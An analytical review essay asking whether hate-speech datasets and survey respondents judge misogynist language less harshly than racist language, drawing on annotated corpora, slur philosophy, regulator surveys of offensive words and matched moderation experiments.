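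The dataset's severity score is of limited help here, because comments about women might score lower on average simply because they are milder. But annotators also answered a direct question about whether each comment was hate speech. A researcher could take comments rated equally insulting and equally dehumanising, and check whether annotators were still less likely to call them hate speech when the target was women. The published totals by target don't show this.

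### Datasets about sexism alone

Datasets that cover only sexism or misogyny avoid the problem that annotators might rank sexism below racism, but they also can't show whether annotators do so. The best known come from competitions in which teams test their detectors on the same posts. SemEval-2023 Task 10 used 20,000 posts from Gab and Reddit, and the 2023 edition of the EXIST competition series used 10,034 tweets in English and Spanish. Both have one label for whether a post is sexist and further labels for details. EXIST, for example, separates sexist posts from posts that report someone else's sexism.

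A "sexist" label in these datasets covers far more than hate speech. Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *GENDIS* that such datasets also lump together posts that mention gender harmlessly and posts that have nothing to do with it. For their own dataset of 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, they asked annotators first whether a comment refers to gender, and only then whether it does so negatively, positively or neutrally. Among gender-related comments with an agreed label, 18% were negative in a random sample, compared with 46% in the whole dataset, which also included comments found by keyword. Keyword sampling more than doubled the share of negative comments, which is a good reason not to compare the share of hostile comments about women in one dataset with the share about an ethnic group in another.

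*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (Gajewska, 2026) covers a language with few such resources. It contains 867 Facebook comments about a media controversy involving the influencer Anna Lewandowska, of which 43.5% are labelled misogyny, 5.1% gender stereotyping and 51.4% neutral. The paper treats misogyny as a form of hateful speech and gives the example of a comment that calls one woman a "wh\*re". The 2017 dataset put comparable tweets containing "h\*e" in its offensive class, but the Polish dataset has no such class and counts rude comments as neutral if they aren't gendered.

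The Polish labels are also weak evidence of what people think, because two language models, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, labelled every comment and a human expert decided only where they disagreed. On 100 comments that the expert labelled independently, the kappa with the expert's labels was 0.60 for GPT and 0.53 for Grok.

Annotators of the 2025 Brazilian corpus faced a choice closer to that of the 2017 annotators. In *MISO-BR*, Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti (2026) had three people label texts as neutral, toxic or misogynistic. "Toxic" covers abuse that isn't specifically directed at women, and the guide separates abuse rooted in gender stereotypes from a personal attack whose target is a woman. The released corpus can't be used to measure how often annotators labeled an insult to a woman "toxic", because it merges "toxic" with "neutral" and includes 81 harmless texts that the researchers added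 so that exactly half of the 896 are misogynistic.

Passos and colleagues also describe ToLD-Br, an earlier, general dataset of about 21,000 Brazilian tweets, in which all three annotators agreed on the misogyny label for only 29 tweets. Yet in the first half of 2022, misogyny was the category of hate speech that Brazilians reported most to SaferNet, a hotline for online abuse, with 7,096 of 23,947 reports. Those people evidently considered misogyny hate speech. But unlike annotators, who have to label whatever the search brings in, they chose what to report.

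### Where the gap appears

| Dataset | Year | Language | How the researchers collected posts | Labels offered | Targets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 2016 | English | Search terms and a few prolific users | Racism, sexism, neither | Mainly women, Muslims and Jews | Untestable: no lesser label |
| Founta and colleagues | 2018 | English | Random sample plus likely abuse | Hateful, abusive, spam, normal | Not recorded | Untestable |
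| Basile and colleagues (HatEval) | 2019 | English, Spanish | Keywords, likely victims, known haters | Hateful or not | Women, immigrants | Untestable: shares set by organisers |
| Ousidhoum and colleagues | 2019 | English, French, Arabic | Slurs and disputed topics | Several types of hostility, more than one allowed | 16 groups | Untestable from published totals |
| Mathew and colleagues (HateXplain) | 2020 | English | Word lists, on Twitter and Gab | Hate, offensive, normal | Ten groups | Present |
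| Measuring Hate Speech | 2020 | English | Reddit, Twitter and YouTube comments | Ten graded questions | Seven groups in the free version | Untestable from published totals |
| Toraman and colleagues | 2022 | English, Turkish | Mostly neutral topic words | Hate, offensive, normal | Topics, not targets | Present, by topic |
| SemEval-2023 Task 10 | 2023 | English | Gab and Reddit posts | Sexist or not, then subtypes | Women | Untestable: no racism |
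| EXIST 2023 | 2023 | English, Spanish | Tweets | Sexist or not, then details | Women | Untestable: no racism |
| Passos and colleagues | 2025 | Brazilian Portuguese | Word lists, target accounts, older data | Neutral, toxic, misogynistic | Women | Untestable: no racism |
| Gajewska | 2026 | Polish | Comments on one controversy | Misogyny, stereotyping, neutral | Women | Untestable: no racism |

Two of the eleven datasets show a gap. They are the only ones that both made annotators choose between hate and offensive language and published some breakdown by group or topic. The other nine can't be tested for the gap, so they aren't evidence against it. Founta's annotators, for example, had to make the same choice, but nobody recorded the targets.

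The two datasets have little else in common. One used slur lists and crowd workers, the other used neutral keywords and students, and their annotation guides differ. A single fault, such as the Hatebase word list, is therefore unlikely to explain both results. But annotators in both cases did not judge the same kind of abuse against different groups, so a lower share for women could reflect differences in what people write about them. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (Yoder, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that the language of hate speech varies with its target. The kind of identity under attack, such as gender or race, appeared to matter more than how powerful the group was.

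The way a dataset is collected can produce gaps this large without any sexism. Madukwe and colleagues describe a dataset whose posts were collected after separate news events for each characteristic. Annotators judged 11.7% of the posts about religion offensive or antagonistic, but only 3.7% of those about race. This threefold difference is larger than the gap between race and gender in either language that Toraman and colleagues studied, although these percentages are shares of all posts rather than of abusive ones. It does not show that annotators care three times as much about religion as about race.

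Rahman and colleagues suggest using matched template sentences to test whether people judge the same insult differently depending on the group it names.

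## Do gendered insults and racial slurs work differently as language?

If the gendered insults in the tweets are a different kind of word from the racial slurs, the 2017 annotators could have labeled the two differently without being lenient about sexism. Someone who calls a woman a "b\*tch" may be insulting only her, whereas someone who uses a racial slur about one man insults everyone of his race. If hate speech is defined as language that attacks a group, annotators would be right to label the slur hate speech and the insult merely offensive.

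### Is "b\*tch" a slur?

Philosophers of language have usually paired each slur with a neutral counterpart, such as "Pakistani" for "P\*ki" or "gay man" for "f\*ggot". On this account, both words apply to the same people, but the slur adds contempt. That explains how a slur aimed at one person also insults the rest of the group, because the speaker despises him for belonging to it.

Gendered insults don't fit this account. The philosopher Lauren Ashwell, in *Gendered Slurs* (2016), argues that "sl\*t", "b\*tch" and "sissy" have no neutral counterparts. "Woman" isn't a neutral counterpart of "b\*tch", because people who use the insult don't apply it to every woman. They use it for a woman they find bossy, spiteful or unfriendly, and "sl\*t" for one who they think has had too many sexual partners. People use both words to accuse women of breaking rules about how women should behave, and "sissy"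 to accuse boys of breaking rules about how boys should behave.

One response is that these words are not slurs, because they lack neutral counterparts. Ashwell concludes instead that slurs don't need them, and that philosophers need a new theory of what slurs mean. This argument assumes that "sl\*t" is a slur, so anyone who doubts that can keep the old theory and call the word an ordinary insult. The choice matters to annotators because Waseem and Hovy's guide counts the use of "a sexist or racial slur" as grounds for a label.

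Other critics doubt that even ethnic slurs have exact neutral counterparts. Foster, in *Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts*, compares a slur and its supposed counterpart to "chick flick" and "romantic comedy", which overlap without covering exactly the same films. Damirjian (2021), in *Rethinking Slurs*, also rejects neutral counterparts. "P\*ki" illustrates the problem, because racists in Britain shout it at Indians and Bangladeshis as well as Pakistanis. If these critics are right, ethnic slurs and gendered insults differ in degree. The people called "P\*kis" are roughly an ethnic group, while speakers use "b\*tches" for whichever women they dislike.

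### Four sentences and three tests

Three simple tests show how these four invented sentences differ: "My neighbour is a P\*ki", "My neighbour is a f\*ggot", "My neighbour is a b\*tch" and "My neighbour is a sl\*t".

The substitution test replaces the insulting word with a plain name for the group. When "My neighbour is Pakistani" replaces a sentence with a racial slur, it makes much the same factual claim without the contempt, but when "My neighbour is a woman" replaces one with a gendered insult, it leaves out the speaker's complaint.

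In the exception test, a speaker applies the word to one person and adds that most of the group are different. "My neighbour is a b\*tch, but most women aren't" makes sense, but "My neighbour is a P\*ki, but most Pakistanis aren't" does so only if the speaker has given the word a private meaning.

The transfer test applies the word outside the group. People call men, exams and broken printers "b\*tches", but nobody calls an exam a "P\*ki".

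| Word | Does a plain group name make the same claim? | Does "but most of them aren't" make sense? | Do people use it outside the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P\*ki | Roughly: "Pakistani" | No | Yes, for other South Asians |
| f\*ggot | Roughly: "gay man" | Barely | Yes, for straight men |
| b\*tch | No | Yes | Yes, for men and things |
| sl\*t | No | Yes | Sometimes, for men |

The results support the idea that annotators were responding to a difference between words. A racial slur is evidence of contempt for a group even in a sentence about one neighbour. With "b\*tch", the rest of the sentence has to identify the group, as in "women are b\*tches", and annotators who saw only a short tweet would often find no group mentioned. This fits the HatEval competition data, in which most of the hateful English tweets about women attacked an individual.

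People also use "b\*tch" to complain about things and when quoting lyrics, which further weakens the reading of it as an insult to a group. It is also far more common in ordinary tweets than the harshest racial slurs. Davidson and colleagues used a collection of tweets by people whose vocabulary resembled that of mostly white or mostly Black American neighbourhoods. Of the 14.5 million tweets from white-aligned users, about 72,500 (0.5%) contained "b\*tch" and 555 contained "n\*gger", so the gendered insult was about 130 times as common. Among the 1.1 million tweets from Black-aligned users, it was about 300 times as common.

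### How offensive do people find the words?

Broadcasting regulators regularly ask the public about such words. For *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and Radio* (2021), the UK regulator Ofcom had the polling company Ipsos MORI survey people about 186 English words and hold group discussions, then use both sets of findings to sort the words into mild, moderate and strong. For *Language that may offend in broadcasting* (2025), New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority asked 1,501 adults whether each of 31 words was unacceptable in every kind of programme.

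| Word | UK rating, 2021 | Totally unacceptable, New Zealand, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| n\*gger | Strong | 70% |
| n\*gga | Not listed | 67% |
| c\*nt | Strong | 66% |
| f\*ggot | Strong | 59% |
| wh\*re | Moderate | 47% |
| d\*ke | Strong | 47% |
| sl\*t | Strong | 46% |
| p\*ssy | Moderate | 42% |
| f\*ck | Strong | 38% |
| b\*tch | Mild | 32% |

"B\*tch" comes last in both countries, and Ofcom also rates "ho" as mild. The 2017 dataset is full of these words, and many other people shared the view of annotators who thought them coarse but not hateful. The British ratings also match a smaller detail of the 2017 study. Davidson and colleagues found "f\*g" in both hateful and offensive tweets but associated "f\*ggot" with hate speech, and Ofcom rates "f\*g" moderate and "f\*ggot" strong.

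But the ratings don't divide neatly into harsh racial words and mild gendered ones. In New Zealand, an average of 53% of respondents found the 11 words about race and ethnicity totally unacceptable, compared with 47% for the five misogynistic ones. That difference is about six points, while the difference between the harshest racial slur and "b\*tch" is 38. A researcher who compares the worst racial slurs with the most common gendered insult will therefore see a much larger contrast than one who compares the whole categories.

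The ratings also show that a word's strength doesn't follow from the way it works. "Sl\*t" and "b\*tch" behave almost identically in the three tests, yet Ofcom rates one strong and the other mild. "F\*ck" is rated strong but insults no group. The ratings are only indirect evidence about annotators' choices, because they measure how shocking a word sounds on television, while annotators deciding between "hate speech" and "offensive" have to judge whether a tweet attacks a group. The respondents were also British and New Zealand adults, whereas the 2017 annotators were Americans.

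The British public seems to make the distinction that annotators were asked to make. For Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), Ipsos surveyed 4,289 adults and ran 24 focus groups. Participants generally found swearing more acceptable than discriminatory language because they didn't see swearing as aimed at particular groups. They considered words about race, nationality and ethnicity among the least acceptable. If people think of "b\*tch" as a swear word, they will judge it by the standard for swearing.

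Context changes these judgements too. In 2016, Ofcom rated "b\*tch" as medium and found that it had more impact when someone used it aggressively or to hurt, IBTimes UK reported. Averaged over all 31 words, 62% of New Zealanders found the language unacceptable in a song on the radio, compared with 75% when a breakfast radio host used it. Annotators who recognised a rap lyric in a tweet may have made a similar allowance.

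### Does the status of the group matter?

A word may also sound worse because of the people it names. Henry, Butler and Brandt (2014), in *The influence of target group status on the perception of the offensiveness of group-based slurs*, asked 214 students at a Midwestern US university to write down the most offensive word they knew for each of 15 groups. The students rated each word from 1 to 11 for offensiveness "regardless of who says it", and then rated each group's status in American society from 1 to 9. For each point lower they rated a group's status, they rated the word for it 0.39 points more offensive on average. Lower status correlated with greater offensiveness for about 86% of the students.

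The histories of real slurs could explain the result just as well as status could, so Henry and colleagues ran another experiment with an invented insult for an invented group. More than 250 people read about "creative developers" in an imaginary workplace, according to Scientific American's *What else can you expect from a crappo?* Participants found the insult more offensive when the story gave the group low status, apparently because they expected low-status targets to be more upset by it.

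This is good evidence that a slur's offensiveness depends partly on social hierarchy and not only on the word's meaning, but it doesn't explain why sexist language would seem milder. The students rated the word for women near the top of the scale, along with the words for African Americans and mentally disabled people. Henry and colleagues also found that words for smaller groups tended to seem more offensive, which would predict a lower rating for the word for women.

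Women's high position is limited evidence because the students chose the harshest word they knew, which for many was probably not "b\*tch", and 165 of the 214 students were women. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that Americans think every insult to women is mild. People may react very differently to the worst gendered slurs and to everyday ones.

### Reclaimed words and African American English

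Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur, using it among themselves as a joke, a greeting or a sign of solidarity. Some Black participants in Ofcom's 2021 groups said "n\*gga" could be a term of endearment, while others felt that "n\*gger" was never acceptable on air, whoever used it. Second-generation South Asian participants were more likely than first-generation ones to have used "P\*ki" as a reclaimed term among friends, though they still rated it strong. Many women call their friends "b\*tch" affectionately, but some feminists object that this only normalizes the insult.

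The speaker's identity can affect how offensive a statement seems, even when it contains no slur. In the two studies in *Whose Words Hurt?*, people's judgements of how offensive apparently descriptive statements were depended partly on whether the speaker belonged to the group being described. This was true of both conservatives and progressives. Annotators reading an isolated tweet don't know who wrote it. They may guess from its dialect, or miss that clue and read a friendly greeting as an insult.

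African American English is a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. Sap and colleagues estimated how likely each tweet in the 2017 dataset was to be in this dialect, using a language model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on census data about race. They then measured how these estimates correlated with the labels. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship, and 0 is none.

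| Dataset | Label | Correlation with African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Hate speech | −0.057 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Offensive | 0.420 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Neither | −0.414 |
| Founta and colleagues | Hateful | 0.141 |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 0.355 |
| Founta and colleagues | Spam | −0.102 |
| Founta and colleagues | Normal | −0.307 |

In the 2017 data, tweets in African American English were much more likely to be labelled offensive but no more likely to be labelled hate speech. Use of the dialect shared about 18% of its variation with the offensive label and 0.3% with the hate speech label (the squared correlations). This matters for sexist language because "b\*tch" was more than three times as common in Davidson and colleagues' black-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones (1.7% against 0.5%). A good part of the apparent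 leniency towards sexist words may therefore reflect how annotators labelled Black speakers' everyday language.

The correlation doesn't prove that annotators reacted to the dialect itself. The researchers collected tweets by searching for words on a slur list, so a tweet in African American English got into the sample only if it contained one of those words. Annotators who ignored dialect and labelled every tweet containing "b\*tch" as offensive would produce a similar correlation.

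Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. They asked separate groups of crowd workers whether each of 1,351 tweets from the two datasets was offensive. One group got no extra information, another saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was encouraged to think about the author's likely race. The first group said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1% for the group shown the dialect and 30.1% for the group encouraged to consider race.

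The tweets were the same, so the information must have made the difference, though some workers may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About 75% of the workers were white. They could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" but had no option for hate speech, so the experiment only covers the line between harmless and offensive tweets. The labelling gap depends on the line between offensive tweets and hate speech.

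Davidson and colleagues provide indirect evidence about that second line. They trained a classifier on each of several datasets and ran each one on white-aligned and black-aligned tweets containing "b\*tch" or "n\*gga". The model trained on the 2017 labels put about 99% of the tweets with "b\*tch" in the offensive class and under 2% in the hate class, but it put 58% of the black-aligned tweets with "n\*gga" and 65% of the white-aligned ones in the hate class. The gap was wider for the model trained on Founta and colleagues' dataset, which classed 91% to 93% of the tweets with "n\*gga" as hateful and 3% to 7% of those with "b\*tch".

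This extends the pattern to a dataset whose labels can't be sorted by target, but only for individual words. It also exaggerates what annotators did. The model trained on the 2017 labels was usually wrong when it flagged a tweet as hate speech, and many annotators had labeled tweets containing "n\*gga" merely offensive. The model had learned to associate the word with hate speech but not to recognize its other uses.

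The same tweets get a very different result under Waseem and Hovy's labelling scheme, which has no "offensive" class. When Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's data, it classed 94% to 96% of the tweets with "b\*tch" as sexism, and the word's meaning can't account for both results.

### Can an insult to one woman demean women in general?

The argument from the three tests assumes that an insult which applies to only some members of a group doesn't attack the group. Several racial slurs are counterexamples. "Uncle Tom" is an insult for a Black person whom the speaker considers too deferential to white people. It has no neutral counterpart, and "he's an Uncle Tom, but most Black people aren't" makes sense. Black participants in Ofcom's groups said that people use "coconut" when a Black person doesn't fit a stereotype of how Black people should be. Like "sl\*t", it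 insults someone for breaking a rule about behaviour.

Yet Ofcom lists "Uncle Tom" and "coconut" under race, and rates the first strong and the second moderate. It lists "b\*tch" under general swearing and "sl\*t" under sexual references, and has no category for sexist words. New Zealand's regulator groups "b\*tch", "sl\*t", "wh\*re", "p\*ssy" and "c\*nt" together as misogynistic. So how the words work doesn't fully explain the categories. Researchers, and perhaps the public, are readier to see a rule about race behind an insult than a rule about gender.

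If men can have many partners without earning an equally contemptuous name, then any woman could be called a "sl\*t" for doing the same, and that threat affects even women whom nobody has yet insulted. Calling a man a "b\*tch" usually means that he is weak or submissive, and it insults him by comparing him to a woman. Ofcom's participants similarly said that people use "p\*ssy" to suggest weakness, and some thought that made it more offensive because it was misogynistic. On this view, the transfer test can't show that an insult has nothing to do with women.

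Milder ratings may then reflect how used to sexism people are. Such attitudes can change quickly. In New Zealand, the share of people who found "c\*nt" totally unacceptable rose from 57% to 66% between 2021 and 2025, and the share for "p\*ssy" rose from 33% to 42%. The words' meanings can hardly have changed in four years. The Broadcasting Standards Authority suggests that heated public and parliamentary debate had made people more aware of misogyny. But the figure for "c\*nt" was 72% in 2013, so opinion has moved in both directions.

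This reply works better for "sl\*t" than for "b\*tch". Someone who uses "b\*tch" to complain about an exam isn't enforcing any rule about women, and a definition of hate speech that covered every such use would be useless to a moderator. But some tweets use "b\*tch" to punish a woman for speaking up, and there it is much less clear whether the insult targets one woman or women in general. The 2017 definition covers language meant to insult "the members of the group" but doesn't make clear whether insulting one member for breaking a rule about her sex counts. Annotators could reasonably have answered either way, and their answers would depend on their view of sexism as much as on their knowledge of English.

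## Do people judge the same attack less harshly when it is about gender?

Gendered insults and racial slurs differ in too many ways for their labels to show how seriously annotators take sexism. Matched comparisons avoid most of this problem by changing only the group that a message attacks. Researchers randomly assign each participant a version of the message, so with enough participants, only the change of target can explain a clear difference in their judgments.

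Researchers have run several such experiments about race, religion and politics, but few include gender. Those few suggest people are slightly more lenient about attacks over gender. The difference is about five percentage points across ten countries and about twelve in the United States, where the 2017 annotators lived. None of these experiments asked participants to choose between "hate speech" and "offensive language", so they measure an attitude that could lead to a labelling gap, but not the gap itself.

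### The same post in ten countries

Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, surveyed 13,475 people in Australia, Brazil, France, Germany, Greece, Slovakia, South Africa, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant read one social media post. The researchers introduced it as an attack on a person for differing from the attacker in one of three ways, chosen at random: skin colour or ethnic group, gender, or sexual orientation.

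The researchers used the same post throughout. It demanded punishment for "them" and continued, "We are not doing enough to rid us of those filthy animals." They adapted it from Twitter's own example of a rule-breaking post, which targeted a religious group.

Participants then chose whether a platform such as Facebook or X should leave the post alone, add a warning label, show it to fewer people, remove it, or suspend the author's account. The researchers counted removal and suspension as "hard moderation".

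| Reason for the attack | Wanted removal or suspension, all ten countries | United States only |
|---|---|---|
| Skin colour or ethnic group | 74.2% | 60.3% |
| Sexual orientation | 71.9% | 59.8% |
| Gender | 69.2% | 47.9% |

Across the ten countries, the five-point gap between ethnicity and gender is statistically significant (p = 0.006). The gaps between gender and sexual orientation (p = 0.066) and between sexual orientation and ethnicity (p = 0.148) are not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Sexual orientation therefore falls between the other two, and the pooled figures don't clearly support grouping homophobia with racism, as Davidson and colleagues did.

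The American figures do fit that grouping. Support for removing the post was almost the same for ethnicity and sexual orientation, and about 12 points lower for gender. Theocharis and colleagues report that the difference between gender and sexual orientation is statistically significant. Davidson and colleagues described the same pattern in 2017.

The size of the American gap is uncertain. If a third of the 1,290 American participants read each version, sampling error alone means the true gap between ethnicity and gender could be anywhere from about 6 to 19 points. Americans' answers also varied more by target than those in most other countries, and results singled out for being unusual are often somewhat exaggerated. But the United States supplied only about a tenth of the sample, so the pooled gap would still be roughly four points without it.

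Americans were also less willing to remove the post whoever it attacked. Overall, 56.1% supported removal or suspension, compared with 82.1% in France, which may reflect law, culture or both. This lower support does not fully explain the wider American gap between the ethnicity and gender versions. The target can sway more people when opinion is evenly split than when nearly everyone agrees, but the American gap is still wider when measured in odds, which allow for this. Americans' odds of wanting removal or suspension were 1.65 times as high for the ethnicity version as for the gender version, compared with 1.28 times in the pooled sample.

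### What the matched post leaves open

The post targets somebody of "a different gender", and the researchers never mention women, so some participants may have pictured a man attacked by a woman. If people are less protective of men, these participants' answers would lower the gender figure and make people seem more lenient about misogyny than they are.

The ethnicity version has the same weakness, because some participants may have pictured a white target. In other American experiments, people were less willing to punish attacks on white people than on Black people. Both figures probably understate how strongly people react when the target is a woman or a member of an ethnic minority, and it isn't clear which one the vague wording affects more.

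The same wording may also mean something different when the target is a sex rather than an ethnic group. Racists do campaign to "rid" countries of ethnic groups, and there is a long history of expulsion and murder behind the phrase. A call to get rid of everyone of the other sex sounds deranged, so participants might reasonably see less danger in it. Part of the five-point gap would then come from how plausible the threat is rather than how much participants value the target.

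Theocharis and colleagues also left out slurs, because few slurs mean the same thing in ten countries. The experiment therefore can't show how participants would have reacted to "b\*tch". It tests reactions to one very hostile post, while annotators spend most of their time on milder ones.

### Insults and threats against women and Muslim immigrants

An earlier experiment named women explicitly, and its participants answered a question closer to the one annotators face. For *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (2025), Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues showed eight invented posts each to 1,390 Germans and 1,232 Americans in 2019, collecting 20,976 sets of ratings. Each post was a reply to someone who belonged to or supported a target group (women, Muslim immigrants, or people on the political right or left). The reply discriminated against, vilified, insulted or threatened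 the group, and the researchers wrote a moderate and an extreme version of each type.

Participants rated how hateful each post was on a five-step scale, which the researchers converted to a 0 to 100 scale. On average, posts about Muslim immigrants scored 7 points higher than posts about conservatives (95% confidence interval 6 to 8), and posts about women scored 4 points higher (3 to 4).

That leaves a gap of about three points between Muslim immigrants and women. One step on the original scale is worth 25 points, so the gap is equivalent to about one in eight participants choosing the next answer up. By comparison, the type and severity of the post changed ratings by up to 42 points, the difference between moderate discrimination and an extreme threat of violence.

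Even the three-point gap may overstate the difference, because Munzert and colleagues used the same wording for every group in only two of their four types of statement. The insults ("are dumb", "are stupid animals") and threats ("should be punched in the face", "should be killed") were identical, but the discriminating and vilifying statements were adapted to each target. One of these statements about women was "Women are just different from men", which only 2% of Americans and 5% of Germans rated very or extremely hateful. The extreme discriminating statement about Muslims was "Muslims should be deported", which has no close equivalent for women. The published averages combine all four types, so they don't show whether the gap remains when the wording is identical.

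Participants in both countries rated "Women should be punched in the face" among the six most hateful statements, but only about 60% rated it very or extremely hateful, and at most 52% wanted the platform to delete it.

Another result bears on the idea that annotators reserve "hate speech" for attacks on whole groups. Munzert and colleagues expected participants to judge a post addressed to "you" more harshly than one about a group, but posts about "all" members of a group scored about 3 points higher. This difference is as large as the one between posts targeting Muslim immigrants and posts targeting women.

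Hateful tweets about women attack individuals more often than those about immigrants do. With the proportions in HatEval's English training data, the 3-point effect of attacking an individual would make the tweets about women seem nearly 2 points less hateful on average, even to people who cared equally about both groups.

The category "Muslim immigrants" combines religion with migration and isn't racial, so the comparison is closer to HatEval's comparison of women and immigrants than to the 2017 study's comparison of sexist language and racial slurs.

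### A German experiment without the gap

One small experiment, *Too civil to care?* (Obermaier, Schmid and Rieger, 2023), points the other way. In it, 130 people in Germany saw a fictitious Facebook thread from the news site *Spiegel Online*. The site's post announced that parliament was discussing a new holiday for refugees, LGBTQIA+ people or women. Below it, a user had left a hateful comment about that group.

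In all three comments, the commenter complained that the group didn't need a holiday, mocked its wish for equal treatment and closed with a hint of violence. The middle part differed. The commenter called refugees parasites whom nobody wanted, complained that gay people could already marry and said that what they did should be illegal, and rejected equal pay for women. The group names also differed. Women were called *Weiber*, a contemptuous German word that the researchers translate as "b\*tches", which sounds harsher in English.

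Participants rated the comment from 1 (civil) to 7 (uncivil). The version about women averaged 6.93, the version about refugees 6.82 and the version about LGBTQIA+ people 6.66. If people were inclined to excuse sexism, the version about women should have been rated the least uncivil, particularly as its middle part was arguably the mildest of the three.

The evidence is weak, though. An overall test of the three averages wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). In a separate model that also covered participants' willingness to object, participants judged the homophobic comment less uncivil than the misogynist one (p = 0.04), but their ratings of the racist and misogynist comments didn't differ significantly (p = 0.21). Only about 43 people read each version.

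The scale was also nearly useless for ranking the comments. The comment about women averaged 6.93 out of 7, so almost everybody must have chosen the top answer, and the comment about refugees scored nearly as high. Participants who thought one was much worse than the other had no way to show it. Rating a comment uncivil is also different from calling it hate speech, since most people would call a lot of ordinary swearing uncivil.

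The participants weren't typical of annotators or of Germans. Their average age was 23, 95% had higher education, and 60% were women, who may have been quicker to notice contempt for women. None identified as gay, which Obermaier and colleagues suggest explains the milder ratings of the homophobic comment. Their result is a reason to doubt that sexism is always judged least harshly, but it doesn't rule out a gap as large as the one Theocharis and colleagues found.

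### How much the target can matter

Several recent American experiments vary the target but leave out women. They still help to put a five-point gap in proportion.

In December 2023, Solomon, Hall and colleagues asked 3,357 Americans what they would do about a series of described posts if they ran the platform (*Illusory interparty disagreement*, 2024). The posts ranged from criticism to incitement, and the researchers randomly varied the targeted group and the post's author. Participants chose to remove 60.4% of the posts about Black people, 58.6% about Jews, 54.8% about Palestinians and 54.6% about white people. Democrats removed more than Republicans, but both parties prioritized Black and Jewish targets over white ones. The gap between Black and white targets was about six points, close to the gap between ethnicity and gender in the ten-country experiment.

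College students made much larger distinctions. In *Expression at the edge*, Abramitzky, Grossman and colleagues (2026) showed 3,065 American students the same offensive statements by a professor and varied the group they targeted. Support for suspending or firing the professor was 33 points higher when the statements targeted Black people than when they targeted white people. The gap was 23 points for Jews, 22 for Muslims and 13 for transgender people. The statements about transgender people come closest to testing gender, but people's views on transgender rights are a poor guide to how they react to insults against women.

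This study also shows that people's willingness to punish a statement can differ from how they label it. The students rated statements about the four minority groups as similarly harmful but were most willing to punish those about Black people.

In a related experiment, Abramitzky and colleagues asked participants to judge a fellow student's remarks about Jews or Muslims. About 90% classified the remark that the group was "the root of all evil" as hate speech, but only about 62% wanted the student suspended or expelled. Theocharis and colleagues measured support for removing posts and suspending accounts, so their figures may be a poor guide to how many participants would have labeled the posts hate speech. Some may have considered the sexist post hate speech but thought a warning label was enough.

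Reactions to violent threats also varied widely by target. *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 5,130 American participants, comparing a post that criticised a group with one that threatened to punch its members in the face. The threat raised support for some action by the platform by 56.7 points when the target was LGBTQ people, 36 points when it was Christian truck drivers and 30 points when it was billionaires. The researchers recruited separate participants for each target, and recruited those for the truck drivers three months later, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than in a single randomised experiment.

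Pradel and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Gubitz, in which white Americans were more likely to see a statement as uncivil when its target was Black, and also when its target was a woman. People can be protective of both women and Black people and still be more protective of one group than the other. The result also suggests that participants in the ten-country experiment might have judged the post more harshly if it had clearly attacked a woman.

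Other research has found that the target hardly matters. Theocharis and colleagues describe an experiment by Rasmussen in which people of different political views supported restrictions on extreme or threatening speech whoever it attacked. Munzert and colleagues found that severity mattered far more than the target group. If annotators reacted the same way, a racist threat and a sexist threat would usually get the same label, and most of the disagreement would be about milder posts.

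### Do people take accusations of sexism less seriously?

Psychologists reported that people worry less about sexism than about racism well before researchers built large datasets of abusive tweets. Czopp and Monteith (2003) asked white participants to imagine someone confronting them about a biased response. Those who imagined being accused of racial bias reported more guilt and less amusement than those who imagined being accused of gender bias.

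Men in Saunders and Senn (2009) were similarly amused when they imagined a confrontation over remarks about women doing the cooking and men's need for women to stay in shape. They called the confrontation "laughable". But these remarks are mild examples of sexism, so comparing them with racial hostility would repeat the problem with the tweets.

A later experiment came closer to a matched comparison. Researchers gave 193 American psychology students a fake test of unconscious bias. They told each student, falsely, that they had taken 409 milliseconds to recognise words about intelligence after seeing Black (or female) faces, but 205 milliseconds after seeing white (or male) faces. The students then read an article, supposedly by the researcher behind the test, that accused people like them of perpetuating racism (or sexism). A photo showed the researcher as a Black or white man or woman.

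Overall, the students didn't accept the accusation of racism more readily than the accusation of sexism. They did so only when the researcher was white, and even that difference was borderline (p = 0.05). When the researcher was Black, they accepted both accusations about as readily, partly because they saw the Black researcher as a complainer. The experimenters concluded that the students had trivialised sexism, but the results fit a more limited claim, that racism was the more persuasive charge when it came from somebody who didn't seem to have a personal stake in it.

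*Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (Wood, Persson and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason for caution. It combines 91 results from experiments in which researchers confronted people about prejudice and then measured their bias. Confrontation reduced bias by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.54), a medium-sized effect. Wood and colleagues tested whether many factors changed the effect, including which group the bias was against, and found that it was largely robust to differences between the confrontations.

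If people dismissed accusations of sexism, confronting them about it should have had much less effect. However, most of the studies tested young white Americans and measured stereotyping immediately after the confrontation.

The older findings also concern how people react when they are accused of bias, while annotators judge what someone else wrote. A man may laugh off an accusation of sexism to avoid feeling guilty, yet judge a stranger's misogynist tweet quite harshly. The findings on guilt and amusement make it plausible that annotators are more relaxed about sexism, but we can't use them to estimate how many labels that would change.

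### How large is the difference once the wording is controlled?

In *Hate speech and hate-based harassment in online games*, Wells, Romhányi and Steinkuehler (2025) asked 602 gamers aged 13 to 25 to rate how dangerous they found common racist and misogynist claims, from 1 to 5. Participants aged 18 or over gave the misogynist claims about 3.4 and the racist ones about 3.9. The researchers chose claims that were common in extremist talk and didn't try to make them equally severe, so the survey gives some idea of how much the choice of examples can matter.

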